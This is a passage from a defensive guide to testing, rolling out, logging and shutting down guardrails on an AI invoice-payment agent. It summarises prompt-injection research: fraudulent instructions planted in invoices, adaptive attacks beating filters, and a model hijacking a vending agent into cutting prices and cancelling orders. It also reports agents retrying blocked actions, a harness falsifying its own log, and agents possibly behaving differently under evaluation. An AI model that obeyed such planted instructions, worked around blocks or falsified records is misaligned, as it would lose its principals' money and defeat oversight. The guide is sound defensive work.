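A good attack test uses real past invoices with the names changed and adds instructions that a fraudster would want the agent to follow. The rest of each invoice should stay intact so that the agent still has a real bill to process. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which is another reason to avoid obviously fake invoices.

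Each rule needs its own attacks. The attacker tries to make the agent pay a new account (Rule 1), pay one vendor more than $20,000 in a day (Rule 2), send an email containing private data (Rule 3), or make a renewal that nobody approved (Rule 4).

The tester should count attempted and completed actions separately. If the agent proposes paying the fraudster's account in 30 of 100 trials and the payment service refuses all 30, the model is easy to fool but Rule 1 works.

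Testers can also check Rules 1 and 2 more quickly, without fooling the model. They replace the model with a script that sends whatever tool calls a completely hijacked agent might send. If the limits hold against the script, they hold however persuasive the invoice is. The judge for Rule 3 and the check for commitments in free text under Rule 4 are themselves models, so testing them requires real attacks.

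### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many published scores come from testing every product against the same fixed set of hostile texts. This takes few resources and makes products easy to compare. However, a defence can score well by recognising those particular texts, while a real attacker will keep changing the text until something works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search, models trained to attack, and a competition with more than 500 people. Two defences that reword the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks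 also beat three commercial or open filters more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

These attackers had advantages that a fraudster might lack, including large amounts of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filter's confidence score. All 12 defences either change how the model reads text or try to detect an attack, and none resembles a bank that pays only listed accounts. The results are a strong reason not to rely on a filter, but they don't count against Rule 1.

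A much weaker attacker can still do damage. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an adaptive version of the AgentDojo benchmark and tested ten defences on five models. A language model rewrites each attack over six rounds, learning only whether earlier versions succeeded. It isn't told which defence it faces. These are some of the results for agents running GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
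|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, which removes suspect text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the percentages won't apply to a current agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, which would have made any defence look excellent. A company should therefore always run its attack tests without the guardrail too.

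Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, such as an online to-do list. The rate fell to 63.9% and then 43.3% as requests became more specific. "Process today's invoices" leaves at least the vendor and the amount to be read from the invoices. The tester should use clerks' actual wording, which may be vaguer still.

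The newest results show the same gap on a much stronger model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 withstood every recorded attack from a 2025 competition, but GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, succeeded just under 4% of the time in the same scenarios. The test left out the protections that surround the model in a product, so the rate in a product may be lower. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

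GPT-Red also attacked an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 (the lowest allowed), order a new item worth over $100 to sell, also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. If software enforced the minimum price, a higher minimum would have reduced the loss even when the agent was fooled.

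### What the competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their stated policies, in 44 simulated workplaces and with 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including some against every model. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the organisers later reused the best attacks, most models broke nearly every policy within 10 to 100 tries.

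*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do harm and hide it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and rules differed from those of the first competition, so the lower rates don't measure a year's progress. Successes accumulated at a steady pace for every model, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

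Unlike an outsider sending invoices, contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They also warn that fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date, and the competition now recurs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds as recent as August 2026, with unintended financial transactions among the harms tested. It also lists a separate bug bounty for attacks on agent products in live use.

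A company testing its own guardrails should use both software and people. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69%. By July 2026, GPT-Red was finding more successful attacks than human contestants in the scenarios it was given, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios it misses. Someone who knows how the company handles credit notes may find a route that no general-purpose attacker would try.

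### Why the agent has to be running

Recording an agent's actions once and checking which of them a guardrail would block takes little effort, but the recording doesn't include what the agent would have done after a block. If a guardrail blocked a $35,000 payment, the invoice agent might try to split the bill, ask a colleague to pay it, or tell the vendor that the money is on its way.

*LEANGUARD* measured how often agents retry blocked actions. When refusals came without a reason, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions.

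Ray tested two judges with the agent running. Across 949 runs, a strict judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded. On the 389 tasks where five attacks had succeeded only with the strict judge, 29 succeeded only without the lenient judge and 22 only with it.

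Ray also proves that no analysis of recordings can reliably predict such effects. Two agents can produce identical recordings and judge scores without a guardrail, but after a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new forbidden action, so only a live test can tell them apart.

The tester should run each task from start to finish, with and without the guardrail. Running the unguarded agent twice also helps, because some outcomes will change by chance. Every run needs a fresh copy of the environment, as in the adaptive AgentDojo tests in *SecPO* (2026). Otherwise, payments reserved in one run would use up a vendor's limit in the next.

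### Can people still work?

Attack tests don't measure false blocks, so the company should also run several hundred ordinary past bills through the agent with and without the guardrails, and compare how many it pays correctly. The sample should include untidy ones such as poor scans, credit notes and bills in euros.

A clerk then reviews each block and decides whether the rules forbade the payment. A hold on an unapproved renewal is not a false block, since Rule 4 requires it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI advice to industrial plant operators, likewise treats holding or escalating as a valid action when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. The tester should still count these holds, because someone has to answer them.

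False blocks can keep an agent from completing its tasks. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI, two of the filters that looked strongest against fixed attacks, cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

Testers should measure the software's delay separately from the wait for a person. The median and the slowest few times are more useful than an average, which can hide the long delays that matter most. If 97 of 100 payments take two seconds and three wait a day for a manager, the average is about 43 minutes, although no payment took close to that time.

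### How many trials are enough

The payment service should return the same result whenever it gets the same request and facts, so one trial of each boundary case is enough, except where timing matters. Tests of a judge or an agent need many trials because model outputs vary from run to run and invoices differ.

Suppose a judge misses 1% of forbidden emails. The chance that it catches all of 300 independent examples is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 300 trials therefore rules out rates much above 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but not 1% itself. As a shortcut, divide 3 by the number of trials:

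| Trials with no misses | Miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 100 | Up to about 3% |
| 300 | Up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% |

When a test finds misses, the report should give a range for the miss rate. Auto mode's 17% miss rate came from about nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases were typical, the Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30% for the true rate.

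The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred copies of one invoice with different vendor names are closer to one trial than to 300. Running ten invoices 30 times each shows how much the model's behavior varies on the same invoice, but very little about how it handles other invoices.

For paired runs, only the tasks whose outcome changed matter. With Ray's lenient judge, 29 outcomes improved and 22 got worse. If the judge made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 40% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the judge helps. The strict judge's split, 34 to 5, would almost never occur by chance.

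None of these calculations covers an attacker who adapts. Like a calibrated threshold, they hold only if future cases resemble the tested ones. An attacker searches for the rare invoice that gets through and then sends it repeatedly, so a 1% miss rate in testing can become nearly 100% in use. Even an attacker who learns nothing between tries, with a 1% chance of success on each, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

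The report of an adaptive test should therefore state the attacker's effort as well as the outcome, for example "no forbidden payment after 100 tries by an attacker who knew the rules". Nasr and colleagues point out that such tests can never prove that a defence is robust and can show, at best, that a serious attempt to break it failed.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

The pass marks below are choices for this company, and the risk owner should agree to them before anyone sees the results.

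| Test | Pass mark | Rerun after a change to |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary cases for all four rules | Every verdict matches the specification | A rule, or the software that applies it |
| 1,000 pairs of simultaneous $12,000 requests | Exactly one payment from each pair | The payment service or its database |
| Every route to the bank | No forbidden payment in the test bank's records | A tool, a credential or a network exception |
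| Failure of each component the checks rely on | No payment without a completed check, and the correct reason in the record | Any of those components |
| A script in place of the model, for one simulated day | Only approved accounts paid, with at most $20,000 per vendor and $100,000 in total | A tool, a limit or the agent's access |
| 300 different emails containing personal data | The judge misses at most 8 | The judge, its instructions or its threshold |
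| Adaptive attacks, 100 tries against each rule | No completed violation | The model, the harness, a tool or a filter |
| 20 renewals the manager should refuse, spread over a month | The manager refuses at least 18 | The approver or the request screen |
| 500 ordinary past bills, with and without guardrails | At most 10 false blocks, and at least 95% as many bills paid correctly | Any of the above |

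Eight misses in 300 is a rate of 2.7%, but this only supports the claim that the true rate is below 5%. Staff will probably have to write most of the 300 examples, and real leaks may be harder to spot than these. The recipient list is therefore still needed even if the guardrail passes the test.

A good result on one test can't make up for a failure on another. In ADMITBench, Misra and colleagues likewise give no overall score to a proposed action that fails any mandatory check. The company should not launch an agent that pays one unlisted account, even if it handles all 500 ordinary bills perfectly.

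When an attack succeeds, the builder should fix the cause and add the attack to the permanent test set. If the builder blocked only the attack's exact wording, the agent would pass the next run without being much safer. The tester should therefore keep some attacks that the builder never sees, and have the adaptive attacker start again after each fix.

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. A new model can change how the agent responds to hostile invoices and to refusals, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in Rule 2, so the boundary cases can wait. The company should repeat the attack tests every three months even if it has changed nothing, because the attackers will have improved.

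## Running guardrails: rollout, records, changes and shutdown

The invoice agent has passed its test plan, but only with a test bank and a few hundred old bills. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that passing such tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour under a real workload or on tasks the tests left out. The company should therefore let the agent take over real payments gradually, and be ready to take the work back.

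### A rollout in three stages

| Stage | What the agent can do | Verdicts | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, at least four weeks | Read real invoices and propose payments, which clerks then make | Recorded only | At most 2% false blocks, and an explanation for every disagreement with a clerk |
| Small group, at least four weeks | Pay ten long-standing vendors, up to $2,000 each and $10,000 in total per day | Enforced | No forbidden payment, and bank records that match the decision records every day |
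| Full use | Pay all approved vendors within the normal limits | Enforced | None, but any forbidden payment sends the agent back to shadow mode |

In shadow mode, the payment tool is replaced by a stand-in that moves no money. The stand-in needs its own ledger to reserve the amount of each payment the guardrails would have allowed. Otherwise the day's total would stay at zero and Rule 2 would almost never refuse a payment.

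Recording verdicts without enforcing them is safe only if the agent can't complete the action. If the agent made real payments during this stage, the log could show "deny" next to a $12,000 payment that had already gone through. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks made after an action can only detect a violation. That may be acceptable for an agent that summarises documents, but a company may not be able to recover a payment.

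Shadow mode is good at finding false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked an agent in daily use for suspiciously repetitive text. On its first live run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the next 26 days. The lack of alarms is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a real fault, so the attack tests are still necessary.

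A policy can also be too cautious. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), two reviewers judged that software could allow 80 of 150 invented cases without asking anyone. Three rule engines each sent 30 of those 80 to a person. Comparing the guardrails' verdicts with clerks' decisions would reveal such a mismatch before it delayed real payments.

The small group is the first to depend on the agent for real payments. Before this stage starts, the company should write down what would end it, such as one payment that no one can explain from the bank's records. It should also name someone who can end the stage without asking the builder. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures.

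### The record of a denied payment

Suppose the agent has paid a vendor $12,000 in the morning and requests another $12,000 at noon. The payment service refuses and writes this decision record:

```json
{
  "record": 20418,
  "time": "2026-12-08T12:04:31-05:00",
  "started_by": "clerk-117",
  "agent": "invoice-agent, release 14",
  "task": "invoices-2026-12-08",
  "request": "req-7f31",
  "action": "submit_payment",
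  "recipient": { "vendor": 4417, "account_ends": "8830" },
  "amount": "12000.00 USD",
  "facts": {
    "amount_due": "12000.00, purchasing system, PO-3306",
    "reserved_today": "12000.00, payment ledger",
    "linked_vendors": "none, vendor records"
  },
  "policy": "Rule 2, version 1.0",
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "over_daily_cap",
  "approval": "none",
  "effect": "not sent to bank",
  "previous_hash": "b41c...",
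  "signature": "9e07..."
}
```

Anyone can redo the sum from the recorded facts and confirm that the payment would have exceeded $20,000. The policy version matters because the cap may change, and a replay has to use the rule that applied at the time. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) tested records of this kind on simulated cloud operations and correctly reconstructed all 7,500 actions that had run.

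*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, sets out a minimum audit record that includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision. A working group adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version in September. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the new version's minimum still omits details such as the recipient. A record with only the minimum fields would show that the agent had tried to pay somebody, but not whom or how much.

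The verdict and the effect need separate fields because they can disagree:

| Verdict | Effect | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Not sent | The guardrail blocked the attempt |
| Allow | Completed | The payment went through as permitted |
| Allow | Unknown | The bank has not confirmed, so keep the reservation and don't retry |
| Deny | Completed | The payment got around the guardrail |
| No record | Completed | The payment took a route that nobody was checking |

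When the bank answers, the payment service should add a later entry with the result and leave the original unchanged.

### Linking the records

The harness, the payment service and the bank each keep their own log. To link these logs, the payment service can create the request number `req-7f31`, return it to the harness and include it in any payment it sends to the bank. The agent must not choose the number. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway to outside AI models that uses such numbers to remove duplicate log entries. The gateway creates the numbers itself because if clients chose them, a client could reuse an old number and its new request might be discarded as a duplicate.

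Losing one log can make a question impossible to answer. In a case Zhao constructed, nobody can establish whether a person approved an agent's email, because the agent's log entry lacks the shared number and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration.

The gateway had a similar problem with real usage records. It first held them in a queue in memory, and silently lost some when the queue filled up or the software shut down. Its engineers switched to the log that the network proxy writes for every request, including blocked ones. The invoice company can reduce this risk by having the payment service save the decision record before sending money, and refuse the payment if the save fails.

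### Protecting the records from alteration

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data does. Each record contains the previous record's hash, so if someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The signature shows that whoever holds the payment service's private key produced the record. Neither the hashes nor the signature protects against a writer that records something false.

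In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, by leaving out a model's reply or adding a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification every time. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, left out replies it had rejected.

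A second log, kept outside the harness, solved most of this. It recorded the traffic with the model and which programs ran. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the first, but a log 1.08 times the size of the first would have been enough for the comparison.

The invoice company already has independent logs of payments, because the payment service and the bank each keep one. Every morning, software should check that each payment in the bank's records has a decision record, and that each allowed payment reached the bank. Checking emails requires the mail server's log. The agent should not be able to write to any of these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

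Signing adds little delay. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, in which a registry signs a list of what an agent may do. A policy service checks each tool call against the list and signs a record of its decision. Over 1,000 requests, the median delay, excluding network travel time, was 53 milliseconds, of which signing took about 10. A prototype by He and Yu had a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, including 1.2 for hashing and saving the record. Its records are hash-chained, with no separate signing step reported.

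The Passport service saves its log entry after returning the decision, so the measured delay excludes about 9 milliseconds. For payments, the entry should be saved first, despite the added delay, because a crash between the two steps could leave a payment with no record. Version 1.0 also checks each call separately, so other software would have to keep Rule 2's running total. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes, the Passport authenticates the agent but not the person behind each message, so its signature wouldn't prove that `clerk-117` started the task. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the Passport.

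### Keeping private data out of the log

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* leaves prompts, tool arguments and personal data out of its telemetry by default. This is sensible, but a record of Rule 2 is useless without the vendor and amount, which are tool arguments. The company should therefore choose which fields to record. The record above has the vendor's number instead of its name, the last four digits of the account, and a purchase order number instead of the invoice text.

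Logging a refusal under Rule 3 needs more care, because copying the blocked email into the log would duplicate the private data. The record should state the kind of data, the intended recipient and a reference number for the email. The email itself can go into a separate store that only the incident team can open, and be deleted automatically after, say, 30 days. A second log needs the same limits on access and retention.

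### Changes that void earlier tests

| Change | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the agent falls for hostile invoices, and what it does after a refusal | Rerun the attacks and the 500 ordinary bills, then return to shadow mode. Keep the old version ready |
| A tool gains a write action | The list of routes to a harmful effect | Block the new action until its owner reviews it, then test every route and tool combination |
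| New data access | The blast radius, since the agent has more to leak | Recalculate it, and test Rule 3 with examples of the new data |
| Longer memory | The assumption that a hostile invoice affects only one task | Plant an instruction in one task and look for its effects in later ones. Make sure staff can erase the memory |
| Edited prompt | How often the agent attempts forbidden actions or asks for help | Rerun the attacks and the ordinary bills, even if the edit is one sentence |

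Rerunning the tests is not always enough. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) studied upgrades to AI components, using robots and other embodied agents as its example. Of the faults its checks found, 60% were found in sandbox tests and 40% in shadow running. Problems with repeated retries appeared only in shadow running, where the timing was realistic. The split will differ for an invoice agent, but badly timed retries are a risk for payments too.

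An agent can also change itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* argues against allowing this during a trial, because the agent in the trial would no longer be the one that passed the tests. If the invoice agent saves lessons from each day's work, the company should freeze that memory during the small-group stage or test each new version as a new candidate.

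Administrators need to check that rule changes have taken effect. If the finance director lowers the vendor cap to $15,000 but the payment service fails to load the new policy, the old cap stays in force. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* also keeps the last working policy when a new one fails to load, but it reports the saved and enforced versions separately so an administrator can spot the difference. A new limit can also block people as soon as it starts, because it counts what they have already spent in the current period. Starting the lower cap at midnight avoids this.

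### Shutting the agent down

Suppose that at 10:00 the company finds a $12,000 payment in the bank's records with no decision record. The person on call should work through these steps:

1. Stop the task. The harness ends every running invoice task and refuses to start new ones.
2. Revoke the credentials. The identity system stops issuing new ones and tells the payment service, mail server and purchasing system to reject those already issued.
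3. Disable the risky tool. The gateway blocks `submit_payment` for every agent, because others may have the same flaw.
4. Check work already handed on. This includes payments scheduled at the bank, emails waiting to go out, jobs passed to other agents and requests awaiting a manager's approval.
5. Repair the effects. The company asks the bank to recall the payment, corrects its books and tells anyone whose data has leaked.

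Steps 1 and 2 are separate because neither does the other's job:

| What the responder does at 10:00 | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Only stops the agent | Someone with a copy of its payment credential can use it until it expires at 10:05 |
| Only revokes the payment credential | The agent keeps running and can send emails with its other credential |
| Both, for every credential | The bank still makes a payment that the agent scheduled for 16:00 |

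A stolen credential can still work after the task ends because a service can check its signature without contacting the system that issued it. The service may keep accepting the credential unless it is notified that the credential is no longer valid. The IETF draft suggests that services subscribe to notices of revoked access, and forbids them to keep using stored credentials or earlier approvals after receiving one.

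The responder should save the logs and the agent's memory before anyone erases or restarts anything. If the cause is unclear, it is safer to disable too much and have clerks pay urgent bills by hand. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance. The payment service could therefore suspend the agent automatically when the records don't match, but a person should decide what to do about the missing $12,000. The company also has to write down the conditions for restarting the agent in advance. At a minimum, the builder should have found the route the payment took, blocked it and added it to the permanent tests.

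### Alerts and false blocks

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A completed payment with no record, or with a `deny` verdict | Shut the agent down immediately |
| Payments continue but decision records stop arriving | Shut the agent down immediately |
| Someone tries to change or delete a record | Call the security team |
| The enforced policy differs from the approved one for ten minutes | Call the builder |
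| Several refused payments trace back to one vendor's invoices | Review the same day for a possible attack |
| More than 30 false blocks in a week | Find out which rule or fact has changed |

The last threshold assumes about 1,000 proposed payments a week and the 2% false-block rate that the test plan allows. At that rate, there would be 20 false blocks in an average week, and chance alone would produce more than 30 in slightly more than 1% of weeks. A real rise may be caused by something other than the agent, such as a purchasing system that has started saving order numbers in a new format.

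The total number of blocks is easier to count but harder to interpret. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that about 10% of his team's session transcripts since mid-May included a block by auto mode. That figure is a useful baseline for noticing change, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct, so a clerk should review a sample of them each week.

A sudden fall in blocks may mean that a guardrail has stopped working. To check, the company can run a script each morning that requests a one-cent payment to a company account that isn't on the approved list. If Rule 1 works, the payment service refuses the request. If the payment goes through, the rule isn't working, but the money stays with the company.

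### Exceptions and drills

Exceptions usually start for a good reason, such as giving an agent web access because a vendor's bills are on a website for a week. If nobody removes the exception, the agent still has web access a year later, and no one remembers why. The software should reject any exception without an end date and check that date each time the agent uses the exception. The rule's owner should have to approve any extension. If the same exception comes up every month, the owner should consider changing the rule.

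OpenAI recommends rehearsing the response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy. The company deploying the agent can run both drills on the test copy, at least once at night, without telling the person on call what has gone wrong. It should time how long the agent takes to stop and how long each credential keeps working afterwards. It should also schedule a fake payment beforehand and check whether the responder finds it.

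A hijacked agent could use up the $100,000 daily limit within minutes, probably before anyone had read the alert. A fast response therefore mainly protects the next day's $100,000, and may not protect even that if the attack starts just before midnight. If the company can't afford to lose that much, it needs a lower cap, because practising the shutdown won't make people fast enough to prevent the loss.

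## Explaining guardrails to security and audit teams

Before the company lets the agent pay anyone, a security architect and a risk owner have to approve it, and an auditor will later check whether they were right to. None of them built the agent, so they need claims they can test without relying on the builder.

### From an engineer's claim to one a reviewer can check

Many reviewers won't accept the statement "The model is told not to pay unknown vendors" because, even if it's true, they still don't know what happens when the model ignores the instruction. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup of more than 80 comments sent to NIST in March 2026, reports that commenters explicitly rejected "the model will refuse" as a control.

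A checkable claim identifies the system that stops the action, the version of the rule, the date of the test and the place where the evidence is. Here are five examples, with invented test results:

| What an engineer might say | What a reviewer can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is told not to pay unknown vendors." | The payment service refuses any account missing from the approved list (Rule 1, version 1.0). On 3 December 2026 it refused 50 of 50 forbidden requests and paid 50 of 50 permitted ones | Test bank's records |
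| "There's a $20,000 limit." | The payment service refuses any payment that would take a vendor above $20,000 in one New York day (Rule 2, version 1.0). All ten boundary cases passed on 3 December. A vendor can still get $40,000 around midnight | Test report and payment ledger |
| "AI screens the emails." | The email tool refuses any address outside the vendor records and staff directory (Rule 3, version 1.0). On 3 December the judge missed 6 of 300 test emails containing personal data | Control sheet and mail server's log |
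| "There's a human in the loop." | The harness holds any payment that matches no contract or purchase order until an authorised manager signs (Rule 4, version 1.0). In November, managers refused 19 of 20 test renewals that they should have refused | Signed approvals |
| "Everything is logged." | The payment service saves a decision record before it sends money, and the agent's credentials can't change the records. On 3 December all 212 payments in the test bank had a record | Comparison with the test bank |

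Three of the checkable claims include a weakness. The risk owner can't accept a risk that nobody has mentioned, so these weaknesses need to be included, even though an engineer may be tempted to leave them out.

The claim that a human is in the loop is the easiest to leave vague. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It asks them instead to name the reviewer, state the reviewer's authority to decide, define the review trigger and escalation route, and record what happens.

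### The review package

A review package for the invoice agent needs six parts:

- a diagram of where data comes from and whose authority each action uses
- an inventory of the agent's tools
- one control sheet for each guardrail
- test results, including the tests that failed
- the remaining risk, with a money figure where possible and a named owner
- a list of who runs each control

The diagram can be very plain:

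```
DATA
  Outsider's invoice -> mailbox -> agent
  agent -> model provider          (receives all the agent reads)
  agent -> email tool -> vendor or staff                  (Rule 3)
  agent -> policy engine -> payment service -> bank
           (Rules 1, 4)     (Rules 1, 2)

AUTHORITY
  Clerk   -> task token -> payment credential -> payment service
  Manager -> signed approval of one renewal -> harness
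```

OpenAI recommends that a threat model show both the data flow and the path of authority. In this diagram, an outsider's text can influence a payment request, but only a clerk can start the task and only a manager can approve a renewal. If a reviewer finds an arrow from the mailbox to either starting the task or approving the renewal, for example because a manager can approve by email, the design has a flaw.

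The inventory lists each tool's version, owner and worst possible effect. It should also list actions the company deliberately gave the agent no tool for, such as adding vendors. Otherwise someone may later assume the omission was an oversight and add the tool.

Who runs each control depends on where the agent runs. When a provider operates the agent platform, OpenAI explains, the provider usually takes on the security of the service and the separation between customers. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach and which actions need approval. For the invoice agent, the division might look like this:

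| Control | Who runs it | What the reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor list, payment cap and approvals | The company | Current settings and a list of everyone who can change them |
| Sandbox and network block | Whoever hosts the agent | A failed connection to a forbidden address |
| Connector to the purchasing system | The company, even if a provider's agent calls it | The connector's permissions |
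| The model that judges emails | The model provider, though the company picks the version and threshold | A promise of notice before the version changes |

Without such a list, each side may assume that the other has a risk covered. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 widely used agents, describes this problem with HubSpot Breeze, a product that lets businesses build their own agents. The supplier can't anticipate every use, so the customer becomes responsible for guardrails specific to each agent, even though the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

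### A control sheet for Rule 3

Rule 3 is the hardest guardrail to explain because part of it makes mistakes. A sheet that claimed "the system blocks personal data" would be false. An honest one might look like this, again with invented results:

```
RULE 3: NO PERSONAL DATA OUTSIDE THE COMPANY

Version         1.0, in force from 7 December 2026
Enforced limit  The email tool refuses any address outside the
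                vendor records and staff directory
                Test: refused 40 of 40 forbidden addresses,
                sent to 40 of 40 permitted ones
Judgement       A model scores all free text and attachments.
                Software blocks any score of 0.30 or more
Judge           mail-judge 2.3, instructions version 5
Misses          6 of 300 emails with personal data (2.0%)
                95% range: 0.9% to 4.3%
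False blocks    9 of 400 harmless emails (2.3%)
                95% range: 1.2% to 4.2%
Test set        Set 4. Staff wrote the emails, and two people
                labelled each one. English only, no scans
Attack test     No leak in 100 tries by an attacker who knew
                the rules
Test date       3 December 2026
On failure      No score from the judge: hold the email
Exceptions      The bank receives payees' names and accounts.
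                The model provider receives what the agent reads
Remaining risk  A dishonest vendor could receive anything the
                agent can read. Nobody can recall a sent email
Risk owner      General counsel. Accepted until 3 March 2027
Run by          Company: address list, threshold, test set
                Model provider: the judge
Retest after    A change to the judge, instructions or threshold
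Evidence        Test report 31, decision records, mail log
```

Few risk owners can tell whether a 2% miss rate is acceptable, so the builder should convert the rate into how many leaks to expect. Suppose the agent writes 200 free-text emails a month and five of them contain personal data. At a 2% miss rate, about one leak a year gets through. At 4.3%, the top of the range, one gets through about every five months. The judge also wrongly blocks four or five harmless emails a month, which someone has to review.

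These estimates assume that real leaks resemble the test emails. They might not, because the sheet lists no scanned documents in the test set, and vendors often send them. The general counsel could refuse to sign until the builder has tested the guardrail on some scans, or have the email tool reject scanned attachments until then.

### The same guardrail as an argument

A control sheet lists the facts about a guardrail but doesn't explain why those facts mean the guardrail works. The builder can add that explanation by writing a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step of the argument. For Rule 3, the claim could be "Even a hijacked agent can't send personal data outside the company, except to approved vendors, the bank and the model provider."

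| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Data can leave only through the email tool, the payment service or the model provider | The tool inventory, and 20 failed connections to other addresses | A new tool or network exception |
| The email tool accepts only listed addresses | The 80 test emails on the control sheet | A false vendor record, or a colleague whose mailbox forwards mail outside the company |
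| The payment service sends the bank only details from company records | Test payments with extra text in every field | An update that lets the model fill in a field |

Writing out the steps can reveal a route that nobody tested. A payment usually carries a short reference that the vendor can read. If the model writes that reference, it can include a home address and leak it without sending an email. The payment service should therefore copy the reference from the purchasing system.

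This argument doesn't rely on the judge, because the claim has to hold even when an attacker fools the judge. The company can separately claim that the judge catches most accidental leaks to approved vendors, and support that with the 300 test emails. If the builder merged the two claims, a reviewer might think that the recipient list also has a 2% error rate, or that the judge is as dependable as the list.

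### Terms reviewers already use

Security teams compare systems using shared lists of risks and controls. OWASP (2025) developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical risks, with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners sorts risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, grouped into families such as Access Control. One reasonable mapping for the invoice agent is:

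| Guardrail | OWASP risk | Five Eyes category | SP 800-53 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: approved accounts | Agent Goal Hijack | Design and configuration, since an outdated list allows too much | Access Control, Configuration Management |
| Rule 2: daily cap | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Privilege | Access Control, System and Information Integrity |
| Rule 3: personal data | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Structural, since the agent gathers sensitive data in one place | System and Communications Protection, PII Processing and Transparency |
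| Rule 4: new contracts | Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Behaviour, since the agent may misread what the clerk wanted | Access Control |
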